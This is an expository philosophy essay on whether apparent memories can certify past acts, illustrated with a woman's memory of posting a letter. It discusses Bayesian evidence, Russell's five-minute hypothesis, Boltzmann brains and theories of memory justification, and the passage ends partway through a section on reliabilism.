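# Whether apparent memories can certify what an agent did in the past

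## Apparent memories, records and three senses of "certify"

The epistemology of memory, a branch of philosophy, asks how memory gives people knowledge of the past, or at least good reason to believe things about it. Suppose Ruth seems to remember posting a letter to her landlord last Tuesday. She can picture the envelope and the postbox on the corner, but she kept no copy or receipt, nobody was with her, and she cannot reach the landlord. All she has to go on is her present mental state, and she could be in exactly that state without having posted anything. She may have written the letter, gone over the errand several times in her head, and left the envelope in a coat pocket.

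Everyday English uses the verb "remember" for several different things. An *apparent memory* is a state that seems to its owner like remembering, whether or not the event happened. A *memory-belief* is a present belief that one remembers an event or an act. Ruth has both, but an apparent memory can occur without a memory-belief. Psychologists have documented nonbelieved memories, in which a person has the full experience of remembering an event but does not believe that it took place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Memory* (2017) describes them as well established. If Ruth knew how often she rehearses her errands, she might have a nonbelieved memory about the letter.

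In the strict sense, a person *remembers* an event only if it happened. Many philosophers defend this use by pointing to how odd it sounds to say "I remember posting it, but I never posted it." Others are not persuaded by arguments from how people talk. They reply that if the same mental process produces both true and false memories, a theory of that process has no reason to separate the true ones, and psychologists seldom do. This report uses the strict sense only for convenience, since "apparent memory" already covers both kinds.

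An apparent memory can also be true without being a case of remembering. C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher argued this in 1966 with a case that can be adapted to Ruth. Suppose she posted the letter and forgot it completely, and years later someone implanted in her a "memory" that happened to match the occasion in every detail. Her belief would be true, but she would not be remembering. Martin and Deutscher concluded that remembering requires the original experience to cause the present state through a stored memory trace. Their causal theory explains why Ruth can be right about the letter by luck. It has become the common view, though some philosophers now reject it.

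A *record* is a present trace, in a mind or outside it, that someone takes to show what happened earlier. A receipt from the post office would be a record of Ruth's errand, and so is her apparent memory once she relies on it. The receipt might be easier for other people to inspect, but it could still be a forgery or belong to another letter.

Ruth's apparent memory is of an event she seems to have lived through, but remembering a fact does not require having experienced it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory*, people today remember that Plato taught Aristotle, though none of them can remember the teaching. People can also remember facts about their own lives this way. For example, someone may remember that she visited a tower as a small child only because her parents told her so.

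### Proof, justification and evidence

To certify an act is to show that it occurred, but "show" can have three senses of different strength. In the strongest sense, proof, an apparent memory certifies an act if it could not exist unless the act had happened. In a weaker sense, justification, it certifies the act if it makes it reasonable to believe that the act happened. In the weakest sense, evidence, it certifies the act if it is more probable if the act happened than if it did not.

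Ruth does not have proof. The coat pocket is enough to show this, and there are far more drastic possibilities, such as Bertrand Russell's hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago with everyone's memories already in place. Remembering, in the strict sense, entails that the event occurred, but this does not give her proof, because her apparent memory does not establish that she is remembering. People do have ways of sorting memories from imaginings. Apparent memories that come from experience tend to have more detail, for instance. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the marks a person can use from the inside separate the two only imperfectly, and Ruth cannot inspect the causal connection that would settle the matter.

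An apparent memory can be evidence, and can justify belief, even though it is not proof. Most of what people reasonably believe rests on evidence that does not entail it. Ruth can reasonably believe that the letter was posted on Tuesday even though she might be wrong, and her apparent memory can be evidence that it was, even though such memories sometimes occur when no letter was posted.

Evidence for a belief can also be far from enough to justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with American mortality figures. Of about 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000, roughly 2.4 million died during that year, so a person picked at random had about a 0.9 percent chance of dying. Some 57 percent of those who died were 75 or older, compared with under 6 percent of those who lived. Learning that the person was 75 or older is therefore strong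 evidence that they died, because people who died were about ten times as likely to be that old as people who lived. But it raises the chance that the person died to only about 8 percent, so it would be unreasonable to conclude from this evidence that they did.

### Reasonable belief and reasons for doubt

Philosophers often call support that suffices for reasonable belief, unless there is reason for doubt, *prima facie justification*, and they call the reason for doubt a *defeater*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* allows for doubt about the belief itself and doubt about whatever justifies it. If Ruth finds a sealed envelope addressed to her landlord in her coat, she has reason to think that she never posted the letter. If instead she learns that she had a high fever on Tuesday night and dreamed about errands, she has reason to think that her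 apparent memory is a poor guide to whether she posted it, but no particular reason to think that she didn't. Either discovery may take away a justification that she had until then.

Some defeaters are weak. For example, Ruth might recall that on Wednesday she had a good reason to doubt that she had posted the letter, but not what the reason was. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as arguably a defeater in its own right, because a reason to believe that one had a reason for doubt is itself some reason for doubt.

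Philosophers disagree more deeply about what justification depends on. *Internalism* is the view that it depends only on a person's mental life, so two people who are mentally alike are equally justified in believing the same things. *Externalism* is the view that facts outside the mind can also make a difference, even when the two people cannot tell. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates internalism with a person who is justified in believing that there are boxes in the basement. On the internalist view, the person is still justified after a neighbour secretly steals them all, because nothing in the person's mind has changed.

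Ruth could have a mental twin, a woman with the same picture of the envelope and the same confidence, but whose memory often turns plans into apparent memories of things done. Ruth's memory doesn't do this, and neither woman knows about the difference. An internalist has to count their beliefs as equally reasonable. An externalist can hold that only Ruth is justified, because her belief comes from a process that usually gets things right. The dispute is only about justification. Neither side needs to claim that Ruth has proof, since even a memory that is usually right is sometimes wrong.

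### The letter in numbers

For certifying as evidence there is an exact measure. Write H for the claim that Ruth sent the letter and E for the fact that she now seems to remember sending it. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim with a probability of 0.75 has odds of 3 (that is, 3 to 1). Bayes' theorem, a result about probability that goes back to the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, then takes this form:

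O(H | E) = O(H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

The left side is the odds that she sent the letter, given that she seems to remember sending it. O(H) is the odds before we take the apparent memory into account. The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as probable the apparent memory is if she sent the letter as if she did not. Doctors use the same ratio when they divide a test's true positive rate by its false positive rate. To convert odds to a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds.

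The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that, leaving aside her apparent memory, the probability that Ruth sent the letter is 0.5. Suppose also that she would have this apparent memory with probability 0.9 if she had sent it and 0.05 if she had not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.05, which is 18. The prior odds are 1, so the new odds are 18, and the probability that she sent the letter is 18/19, or about 0.95.

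The formula also shows how the three uses of "certify" differ. Proof would need the 0.05 to be exactly zero. Evidence needs only a ratio above 1. For justification, the formula does not set how probable a claim must be before belief in it is reasonable, and the probability it gives depends on Ruth's prior probability. If there had been a postal strike on Tuesday and every postbox on her street had been sealed, the prior probability might have been 0.01. The same apparent memory, with a ratio of 18, would then raise the probability to only about 0.15. She would have good evidence that she sent the letter but, on balance, better reason to think that she did not.

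Next, add a chance of tampering. Suppose that there is a probability of 0.2 that someone has implanted this apparent memory in Ruth, and that the implanter always succeeds and acts without regard to whether she sent the letter. Her two probabilities have to change. If she sent it, she has the apparent memory for certain in the 0.2 of cases with an implant and with probability 0.9 in the rest:

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92

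If she did not send it, the corresponding sum is:

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24

The likelihood ratio falls from 18 to about 3.8, and the probability that Ruth sent the letter falls from about 0.95 to about 0.79. Nearly all of the fall comes from the second sum, the chance of an apparent memory without a posting, which has grown almost fivefold. The chance of an apparent memory after a real posting has hardly changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the general idea that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. Here the competitor is the hypothesis that Ruth never sent the letter, which now readily explains her apparent memory.

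It helps to picture 1,000 people in Ruth's position, half of whom sent their letters. Of these, 580 end up with the apparent memory:

| | Apparent memory implanted | Apparent memory not implanted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent the letter | 100 | 360 | 460 |
| Did not send it | 100 | 20 | 120 |

The 0.79 is 460 out of 580. But 100 of those 460 people are in the position Martin and Deutscher described. They sent the letter and seem to remember sending it, but their apparent memory has nothing to do with having sent it. If the act caused the other 360 people's apparent memories in the right way, the probability that Ruth is remembering is 360 out of 580, about 0.62. So a belief about what one did can be considerably more likely to be true than the belief that one remembers doing it.

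A more accurate memory would not help Ruth much. Even if, implants aside, she always had the apparent memory after sending a letter and never had it otherwise, the 0.2 chance of an implant would limit the likelihood ratio to 1/0.2 = 5, and the probability that she sent the letter to about 0.83. Several agreeing memories of the errand would not add much either if one implanter could have supplied them all. To do better, she needs some reason to think the chance of tampering is below 0.2. A more vivid memory of the postbox does not give her one if an implanter could have supplied the vividness too.

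These probabilities can be read in two ways. Subjectivists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, take probabilities to measure a particular person's confidence, so what counts as evidence always depends on what that person already believes. The 0.2 can also be read as a frequency, the share of people in Ruth's position whom somebody has in fact tampered with. If Ruth has never heard of implanters, the probability for the letter is 0.95 on the first reading and 0.79 on the second. An internalist will judge whether her belief is reasonable by what she has to go on, while an externalist may give weight to the implanters she knows nothing about.

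If the implanter reaches everyone, the example separates justification from evidence in the opposite direction from the mortality figures. By the frequencies, people who sent the letter and people who did not are then equally sure to have the apparent memory, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the apparent memory is no evidence. But Ruth, who suspects nothing, has the same mental life as before. If her apparent memory made her belief reasonable then, an internalist has to say that it still does.

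## The hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago

If Ruth left a letter in her coat pocket, she would be wrong about one errand. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), the British philosopher Bertrand Russell described a possibility in which she would be wrong about nearly everything she seems to remember. The world might have begun five minutes ago, complete with half-worn coats, yellowed letters, and people who seemed to remember decades that never happened.

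He reached this possibility from a point about what memory-beliefs consist of. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everything that makes up a memory-belief exists now, and not at the past time that the belief is about.
2. No event at one time logically requires an event at any other time.
3. So people could have exactly the memory-beliefs they now have even if there had been no past.

When Ruth believes today that she remembers posting the letter, her mental picture of the envelope, her confidence and her thought that she posted it last Tuesday all occur today. The belief is about Tuesday's postbox, but the postbox is not part of the belief. The claim that events at different times are independent concerns only logic. Laws of nature may connect a dropped glass with a broken one, but there is no contradiction in describing a glass that falls and stays whole. Nor is there a contradiction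 in describing Ruth exactly as she is this minute and adding that nothing came before.

So no discovery could refute the hypothesis. If Ruth's landlord rang to thank her for the letter, his call would be happening now, and a world five minutes old could contain a landlord holding a letter and seeming to remember opening it.

Russell called the hypothesis "logically tenable, but uninteresting", as he thought all sceptical hypotheses were, and did not take it as a reason to doubt the past. He used it to work out what happens when people remember. If the states that people call knowledge of the past could be just as they are without a past, then a description of those states needs to mention only present things, and he could ask which ones. Mental images are not enough, because a picture of a postbox does not by itself suggest any connection with something that happened before. Ruth could have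 the same picture while planning next week's errands. Habits are not enough either, because the idea of a habit already involves similar events at different times, and a person who is confident that habits exist is trusting memory. Russell concluded that remembering must also involve a belief.

The argument shows that apparent memories are not proof, but it gives no reason to think the five-minute hypothesis at all probable. Suppose that the hypothesis has a probability of one in a million, and that Ruth would be certain to have her apparent memory if it were true. If it is false, the numbers from the first calculation about her letter hold. The probability that she posted the letter is then still about 0.95, since the five-minute hypothesis lowers it by only about two millionths.

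### Attempts to show that the hypothesis is impossible

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm argued in "Memory and the Past" that the hypothesis is not logically possible, and James Cornman answered that it is. Naylor examined both sides in *On remembering an unreal past* (1966) and argued that three things cannot logically all be true: people seem to remember certain events, there are records of those events, and the events never happened.

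If this were right, Ruth's apparent memory of posting the letter, together with a post-office receipt, would logically entail that she posted it. That is hard to believe even about a single errand, because someone could, without contradiction, have implanted the apparent memory and forged the receipt.

A defender of Naylor could reply that a forged receipt is not a record of a posting, just as a false apparent memory is not a case of remembering. But in that sense of "record", a record by itself guarantees that the event happened, and Ruth's apparent memory adds nothing. She would also have to find out whether the slip of paper in her hand is such a record, which is no easier than finding out whether she posted the letter.

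The claim is more plausible about the past as a whole. Suppose everyone's apparent memories agree with one another and with every document, fossil and tree ring, but none of the events they point to happened. This is a contradiction if a statement about the past is true because it agrees with memories and records, but not if an event either happened or did not, whatever traces there are now. So the dispute is about what makes statements about the past true. Most people take the second view without noticing, and I suspect they are right.

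Thomas Baldwin's *Russell on Memory* (2001) challenges the claim that everything in a memory-belief is present. Russell himself had once denied it. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) he held that remembering puts a person in direct contact with the past event, so that the event is itself part of the remembering. On this view, a misleading memory involves contact with something else. When George IV seemed to remember fighting at Waterloo, he may have been in contact with his own repeated claims to have been there. In a 1913 manuscript Russell more cautiously suggested that the contact might reach back only about thirty seconds. Baldwin points out that Russell could then have disproved the hypothesis that the world began thirty seconds ago, but not that it began five minutes ago.

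By 1921 Russell had abandoned direct contact, and Baldwin bases a different reply on the theory that replaced it. On that theory, what a mental image means depends on its causes and effects. Ruth's image is an image of a postbox partly because postboxes indirectly caused it. If there had been no past, her images would have no such causes, so they would not be about anything and could not even be false memories of an errand. So if her apparent memories mean something, there was a past. A sceptic can question whether they mean anything, but he needs meaningful thoughts of his own to state his hypothesis.

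Even if Baldwin's argument works, it shows very little about any particular act. He allows that any given memory may be wrong, and his argument requires only enough of a past for people's images to have acquired their meaning.

A more general problem for such replies is that the starting date can be varied. In *The Age of the Universe*, Acock (1983) argued that the three most widely accepted solutions to the five-minute problem all fail, in each case by introducing rivals to the five-minute hypothesis. The same device is used in the problem of induction, the problem of what justifies people in expecting the future to be like the past. Any set of observations that fits one generalisation also fits others that agree with it up to today and differ from it tomorrow. Similarly, today's memories and documents fit a world that began five minutes ago, but also one that began an hour ago or last Wednesday.

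Some of these rivals differ on whether Ruth posted her letter. If the world began last Monday, she may well have posted it on Tuesday, although her childhood never happened, but if it began on Wednesday, she did not post it. She cannot work out which of these worlds she is in from anything she can observe now. A woman who came into existence on Wednesday could also have walked past plenty of postboxes by now, so her images might have all the causes that Baldwin's argument requires.

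### Reasoning one's way to doubt

Another kind of reply addresses the person who doubts the past because of this possibility, without disputing the possibility itself. Scepticism about the past is the view that people neither know nor have justification for most of what they believe about it. A sceptic need not believe that the world is five minutes old, only that nobody is justified in ruling it out.

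Susanna Rinard's *Reasoning one's Way out of Skepticism* sets out the sceptic's case with a brain in a vat. Its makers want it to have a typical human experience but can afford to keep it alive for only one minute, so they fill it with false apparent memories. The sceptic argues that Ruth's evidence about the past is limited to how the past seems to her. This evidence is equally to be expected whether she has an ordinary past or is the brain in the vat, and neither possibility is more worthy of belief before the evidence comes in. The sceptic concludes that she is not justified in believing that she has existed for more than a minute. But she knows that if she posted a letter last Tuesday, she has existed for more than a minute, so she is not justified in believing that she posted the letter.

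Many people will want to reject the sceptic's claim that the two possibilities start out equally probable. The likelihood ratio between them is 1, so by Bayes' theorem Ruth ends with the same probabilities she started with, and she might reasonably start with a very low one for the vat. Rinard argues that anyone who accepts all the sceptic's premises will end up with beliefs that no rational person could hold at the same time, but she does not try to say which premise is false.

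Rinard's argument depends on what she calls complex reasoning, which has too many steps for a person to hold in mind at once. By the end of a long proof, a person no longer has the early steps in mind and has only an apparent memory of going through them. Rinard imagines Candace, who has just reached the conclusion of such an argument when she learns that she has taken a drug that produces false apparent memories. Candace should suspend judgment about whether she went through the argument and, if she has no other grounds for the conclusion, about the conclusion too. If scepticism about the past is right and nobody is justified in trusting apparent memories, then everyone is always in Candace's position and cannot justifiably believe the results of complex reasoning.

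But the case for this kind of scepticism is itself complex reasoning, so someone who accepts it believes the conclusion while also believing that it is not rational for her to do so. Rinard compares her to Randall, who invests his savings because he believes that the stock market will return at least 8 percent a year, while also believing that his evidence does not justify this belief. It is hard to see Randall as rational.

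Rinard argues that suspending judgment also fails. If a long argument convinces someone to suspend judgment, she is relying on complex reasoning while suspending judgment about whether anyone may rely on it. If she also suspends judgment about whether she should suspend judgment, she no longer has a reason not to believe that her hands are there when she sees them. Since belief, disbelief and suspension of judgment cannot all be irrational, Rinard concludes that rationality requires people to reject scepticism.

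Rinard accepts that her argument will persuade only those sceptics who agree that it is always irrational to hold a belief while thinking it irrational, and that rationality cannot forbid every option. Some philosophers reject the first claim, and some reject the second. Rinard also discusses a person with a much larger mind, who could take in the whole case for scepticism at once and so accept it without relying on memory. She answers that ordinary people should not copy this person's belief, because in them it would undermine itself. That may be right, but it suggests that ordinary people are kept from scepticism partly because they cannot think of many things at once, which is not a fault in the sceptic's premises.

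The argument is about what it is rational to believe. If it succeeds, Ruth should reject the view that her beliefs about the past lack justification. It would not follow that the world is more than five minutes old, and a brain in a vat could go through the argument just as well.

*Time traveler confirms five minute hypothesis!*, a 2024 paper by the philosopher Roy Sorensen, discusses whether an agent in a world that began five minutes ago would have time to reason about the five-minute hypothesis. If the reasoning takes more than five minutes, it seems that nobody could complete it in a world where the hypothesis was true. Sorensen replies that reasoning requires *personal time*, roughly the time that a person's own wristwatch measures. The philosopher David Lewis introduced this idea to make sense of stories about time travel. For example, a time traveller could do an hour's reasoning in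 a world less than five minutes old by thinking for four minutes, going back to the world's first moment, and repeating this until her watch showed that an hour had passed.

This answers the objection about duration, though a sceptic could also have moved the beginning of the world back by an hour. It does not help against Rinard's argument, which is about trust in memory and would apply however long the reasoner had. On her last trip the traveller still has only an apparent memory of the earlier ones. She differs from someone who came into existence with the same apparent memory only in that her earlier thinking caused it, and neither of them can check this from the inside.

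### Brains that form by chance

So far nothing has given the five-minute hypothesis more than a negligible probability, but some theories in physics imply that something very like it is highly probable.

These theories depend on the idea of entropy. The entropy of a state measures how many microscopic arrangements look like that state on a large scale. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for it is S = k log W, where W is the number of arrangements (strictly, a volume in the space of possible arrangements) and k is a constant. A gas in a box, for example, has an enormous number of possible arrangements, and in nearly all of them the gas is spread evenly. Entropy tends to rise because there are far more high-entropy arrangements than low-entropy ones, and this tendency is the second law of thermodynamics. A gas that has reached the highest entropy available is in equilibrium, and it no longer changes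 on a large scale.

But the second law is only overwhelmingly probable, not certain. Now and then the particles of a gas in equilibrium will by chance move into a state of lower entropy. In units where Boltzmann's constant is 1, the probability of a drop of size ΔS is proportional to e^(−ΔS), so large drops are exponentially rarer than small ones. Given enough time, large drops will still occur, and one could produce a brain with its neurons arranged just as Ruth's are now. Physicists call an observer that forms this way a *Boltzmann brain*.

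Such a brain would seem to remember a past, but its apparent memories would be unrelated to anything that had happened. The physicist Sean Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, explains this with a photograph of a birthday party. Ordinarily the photograph is good evidence of the party, because the party helped to produce it. A photograph that formed by chance would almost certainly have no party behind it, since a fluctuation that produces only the photograph is much smaller, and therefore much more probable, than one that produces a party and then a photograph of it. The same holds for a brain with apparent memories of a party. Carroll notes that such a brain would usually form as slowly as it later falls apart, by the same process in reverse.

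Boltzmann suggested that the whole visible world might be a chance fluctuation in an infinitely old universe. In 1931 the astronomer Arthur Eddington pointed out that a fluctuation the size of a galaxy is far bigger than needed to produce an observer, so if Boltzmann were right, observers should expect to find only as much order around them as their existence requires.

Whether Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers depends almost entirely on how long the universe lasts. Carroll estimates that a brain needs at least 6 × 10^23 protons and neutrons, and that in a cold, nearly empty universe its formation would mean a drop in entropy of about 10^66. The rate at which such brains form is then around e^(−10^66), a number so small that the choice of units makes no difference. He compares two imaginary universes, each about as large as the part of our own that we can observe:

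| | Short-lived universe | Long-lived universe |
|---|---|---|
| Duration in seconds | about 10^18 | about e^(10^122) |
| Ordinary observers | between 10^11 and 10^124 | between 10^11 and 10^124 |
| Boltzmann brains | effectively none | about e^(10^122) |

The short-lived universe lasts about as long as ours has so far. In the long-lived one, the tiny rate hardly matters, because multiplying e^(−10^66) by e^(10^122) gives an exponent of 10^122 − 10^66, which is almost the same as 10^122.

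For most of the twentieth century, cosmologists had no practical reason to worry about this. A universe that collapsed would not last long enough to produce Boltzmann brains, and one that expanded forever would thin out until there was nothing to make them from. In 1998 astronomers found strong evidence that the expansion is speeding up. The simplest explanation is that empty space has a constant energy. If it does, quantum theory implies that the universe will approach an almost empty state with a very low, fixed temperature, and it might stay that way forever. This state resembles Boltzmann's gas in equilibrium, and it is arguably what the standard cosmological model predicts.

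Physicists disagree about whether such a universe would produce Boltzmann brains. Carroll and two colleagues argued that in its final quantum state nothing changes, so nothing fluctuates, but their argument depends on a disputed view of what happens inside a quantum state. Empty space might also decay into a different state before many brains could form. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) describes an eternal universe that keeps returning exactly to a low-entropy state. It returns much sooner than it would by chance, so Boltzmann brains could be rarer in it than ordinary observers.

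If Boltzmann brains do dominate, 0.999 replaces the probability of one in a million in the calculation with the five-minute hypothesis. The probability that Ruth posted her letter then falls from about 0.95 to less than one in 2,000.

Looking around does not help her. She might say that she has arms and legs and is sitting in an office, but chance can produce those too. Carroll imagines a scientist who points his telescope at the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, waits a second, looks again, and finds it still there. If the radiation were a fluctuation, it should have vanished. But the test relies on a memory of the first look, and in a universe full of fluctuations, most observers who seem to remember having just made this test are fluctuations themselves.

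### The Past Hypothesis

The same difficulty arises without speculation about the distant future, because the basic laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time. *Topics on Foundations of Physics* (2026) gives the example of someone who remembers that a half-melted ice cream was more frozen a little while ago. Statistical reasoning correctly predicts that the ice cream will probably be closer to equilibrium in a few minutes. But the same reasoning, applied to the past, implies that it was probably closer to equilibrium a few minutes ago too. The memory of a firmer ice cream would then almost certainly be false, as would almost every other memory and record.

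*The Thermodynamic Arrow* recounts how the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker applied the point to documents. A document is orderly and therefore improbable. It can count as a trace of the past only if people assume that a still less probable state came before it. Without that assumption, it is by far most probable that entropy is at its lowest right now and that the past described in documents is an illusion.

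The Past Hypothesis, which the philosopher of physics David Albert defends, supplies the assumption by stating that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. Someone who calculates probabilities from the present state and the laws alone will conclude that the ice cream was never frozen. Once she adds a low-entropy beginning, the most probable histories are ones in which entropy has been rising ever since, ice creams start out frozen, and people usually did post the letters they seem to remember posting. Given the hypothesis, Ruth's apparent memory is once again more probable if she posted the letter than if she did not, though this does not guarantee that any particular memory is true.

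The laws of motion do not imply the Past Hypothesis, since they do not distinguish past from future. Observations alone cannot support it either. Astronomers have a great deal of evidence that the early universe had low entropy, but that evidence consists of present records, whose reliability was already in doubt.

### What cognitive instability shows

Carroll rejects the quick argument that the whole problem can be dismissed because, if the universe were full of Boltzmann brains, we would probably be Boltzmann brains, and we obviously aren't. It isn't obvious, for the same reasons that the scientist with the telescope failed. The argument also assumes that people should reason as if they were picked at random from all observers, which has strange results. Suppose there is an even chance that a trillion intelligent creatures live in the atmosphere of Jupiter. If we reasoned as though picked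 at random, the fact that we are human would lower that chance to under one percent before anyone had looked.

He argues instead that theories on which Boltzmann brains dominate are *cognitively unstable*, a phrase he takes from Albert. Suppose a cosmologist believes such a theory because of observations and calculations. The theory implies that she is almost certainly a fluctuation whose apparent knowledge of them formed by chance. So if the theory is true, she has no good reason to believe it. The theory might be true, but nobody could be justified in believing it while accepting its implications.

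This does not show that the theory is false. Suppose Ruth finds a sentence in her diary that reads "A machine filled this diary with random sentences." She cannot reasonably believe it just from reading it, because if it is true, its presence in the diary is no reason to believe it. But it may still be true.

Carroll agrees that people might be fluctuations with completely false memories, and that no evidence could make this noticeably less probable. He proposes giving cognitively unstable theories a prior probability of zero, or close to it, partly for the practical reason that science could not go on otherwise. He would reject these cosmological theories rather than keep them and assume that humans are among the lucky observers, because humans have no way to check whether they are.

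That last step is the most doubtful. How long the universe lasts does not depend on what scientists need in order to trust their instruments, even though it may well be unreasonable to believe a theory that destroys one's reasons for believing it. Carroll objects to deciding without looking whether Jupiter has inhabitants, yet a prior of zero seems to decide the future of the universe in much the same way. Such a prior is easier to defend as a policy about which theories to work on than as an estimate of which are true.

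*Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument* (2024) makes the related charge that the usual argument for being a Boltzmann brain contradicts itself. Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025) set out this charge step by step in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*. The usual argument starts from the laws of physics and the records that people have now. But laws relate states at different times, so present records support them only if those records are a reliable guide to past experiments. If people assume that the records are reliable, they must conclude that they are not Boltzmann brains. If they do not assume this, they have no grounds for accepting the laws that the argument depends on.

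Wolpert and colleagues prove that someone who reasons in this unstable way has assigned inconsistent probabilities. She has to change at least one of them, but the instability does not determine which, and it has no bearing on whether she is a Boltzmann brain. They add that if premises lead to a conclusion that contradicts them, it is natural to blame the premises, and by that standard the contradiction would refute Newton's laws.

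Wolpert and colleagues also find that the Boltzmann brain hypothesis and the Past Hypothesis have the same form. Each assumes the entropy of the universe at a single moment, from which its entropy at other times is inferred. That moment is now for the Boltzmann brain hypothesis and the Big Bang for the Past Hypothesis. They think that a consistent reasoner should use all the data she considers reliable, which means using the entropy at both moments. For at least some values of the two entropies, this rules out the Boltzmann brain hypothesis. It may also imply, oddly, that entropy was falling in the very recent past, although it had risen over the longer run. But only someone who already trusts astronomical records can use the entropy at the Big Bang as data, and a person who doesn't trust them need not start to, however much data she has.

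Finally, they describe a version of the hypothesis that is cognitively stable. Suppose that the universe fluctuated down to its lowest entropy in the year 1000, and that entropy has been rising ever since. Records of the last thousand years would then be as reliable as people take them to be, including the records of every experiment that supports modern physics. Someone could believe this without losing her reasons for believing the physics behind it. This version is less probable, however, because a fluctuation large enough to produce the whole medieval world is enormously rarer than one that produces a single brain. If it were true, Ruth could still have posted her letter last Tuesday, but Plato would almost certainly never have taught Aristotle.

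## Whether seeming to remember justifies belief

Suppose that Ruth posted a letter to her landlord last Tuesday. Nora came into existence a moment ago with a mind exactly like Ruth's, including a mental image of the envelope and confidence that it went into the postbox on the corner. So Nora also believes that she posted a letter to her landlord on Tuesday, although she has never posted anything and has no landlord. Russell's argument allows for such a person. Neither woman has ever considered that people might come into existence fully grown, so neither has any special reason to doubt her memory.

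Ruth's belief is true and Nora's is false, but a false belief can still be reasonable. An internalist has to say that the two women are equally justified, because their minds are the same. This leaves open how justified they are, since a sceptic about the past could agree and add that neither is justified at all. To show that both are justified, a philosopher has to find something in the mental state they share that supports the belief.

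### Seeming to recollect

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American philosopher John Pollock held that anyone who seems to remember something has prima facie justification for believing it. On this view, Nora's belief is as well justified as Ruth's and just as easy to undermine. If each woman found a convincing letter saying that she had come into existence that morning, both would lose their justification, even though Ruth's letter would be false.

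Philosophers who agree with Pollock disagree about why seeming to recollect something justifies believing it. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee appeal to what recollecting is like. When Ruth recollects posting the letter, her experience presents it as true that she posted it, much as seeing a postbox presents it as true that there is one in front of her. Berit Brogaard appeals to the way an apparent memory can persist despite evidence against it. Robert Schroer thinks that seeming to recollect something justifies a person in believing that she once justifiably believed it, which in turn supports believing it now.

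All three accounts can treat the two women alike. On Schroer's account, Nora is justified in a second false belief, that she once had good reason to think she had posted the letter. Brogaard's account is the hardest to apply to Nora, because nothing in her mind has yet persisted for more than a moment. It covers her only if what matters is that her apparent memory would survive contrary evidence.

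McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, doubts that remembering is enough like seeing for any such view to work. Someone who hallucinates a dagger seems to see something dagger-like in front of him, but someone who seems to remember that Hannibal was a Carthaginian need not have any comparable experience. The same is true of seeming to remember that an equation has two solutions. Many remembered facts come up in the middle of a train of thought without any feeling of remembering.

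Pollock argued that remembering resembles perception because people can seem to remember things they believe to be false. McGrath explains such cases differently. Suppose someone has believed for years that there were three Peloponnesian Wars and one Punic War, and then learns that it was the other way round. She may still feel drawn to her old belief, but this feeling is left over from the belief and was never separate evidence for it.

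These objections are about memory for facts and are weaker against apparent memories of acts. McGrath himself accepts that an apparent memory of an event consists at least partly of images. Ruth and Nora each picture a postbox, and picturing one is much more like seeing than remembering the number of solutions to an equation is. So Pollock could be right about beliefs about what one did, even if he is wrong about beliefs about ancient history.

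His view also seems to cover only what a person is recollecting at the time. While Ruth is asleep she still believes that she posted the letter, and the belief still seems justified, but she isn't recollecting anything. Some philosophers reply that being disposed to recollect posting it is enough. Alvin Goldman objected with a case like that of a man who has forgotten his childhood telephone number but would recognise it at once if someone read it out to him. Until someone does, he has no justification for believing that this was his number, so being disposed to have evidence is not the same as having it.

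### Forgotten evidence

People often keep a belief after forgetting their original evidence for it. McGrath is confident that Rome and Carthage fought three Punic Wars, but he can give hardly any evidence for it. The other things he knows about the wars do little to show that there were exactly three. He can give better evidence that it will rain later in the week, since he has just read the forecast. Still, it is reasonable for him to be more confident that there were three wars than that it will rain. The problem of forgotten evidence is to explain how this confidence can be reasonable.

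The problem counts against any theory on which a belief stays justified only while the person still has her original evidence, but not against Pollock's, because he can say that McGrath still seems to recollect that there were three wars. Conee and Feldman add that people usually also have some general evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who has forgotten how he learned Fred's name may still have reason to think that he generally forms beliefs for good reasons and that his memory is fairly accurate.

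A simpler solution is *preservationism*, the view that if a person was justified in forming a belief, it remains prima facie justified for as long as it stays in memory. McGrath had good grounds when he learned about the Punic Wars, and he has kept the belief ever since, so it is still prima facie justified even though the grounds are gone.

Tyler Burge defended preservationism by considering long proofs like those Rinard discusses. If a mathematician had to prove each early line again whenever she used it, she would never finish. Burge concluded that memory must carry forward her original justification. McGrath replies that the mathematician must be justified in relying on her early lines when she uses them, but it doesn't follow that her justification must be the original one. It could come from her now seeming to remember that she proved them.

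Ruth's belief about the letter fits preservationism well. She saw the envelope drop into the postbox, was justified in believing that she had posted it, and has believed it since. Preservationism alone implies nothing about Nora's belief, because she never had any justification to keep. Matthew Frise distinguishes preservationism from *anti-generativism*, the view that memory cannot create justification and can at most keep what came from elsewhere. If anti-generativism is also true, Nora's belief is unjustified, because memory is its only support. Many preservationists accept both views, so they have to say that Ruth is justified and Nora is not.

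### Reliable processes

*Process reliabilism*, which Goldman developed, is roughly the view that a belief is justified if the process that formed or maintained it tends to produce true beliefs. Memory needs a different test because it usually works on beliefs a person already has, and if those are false, even a perfect memory will return false beliefs. So Goldman asked whether memory tends to produce true beliefs when it starts with true ones. If it does, and the beliefs it starts with are justified, the beliefs it produces are justified too.

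This solves the problem of forgotten evidence much as preservationism does. McGrath formed his belief about the Punic Wars by a reliable process, such as listening to a good teacher, and a reliable memory has kept it.

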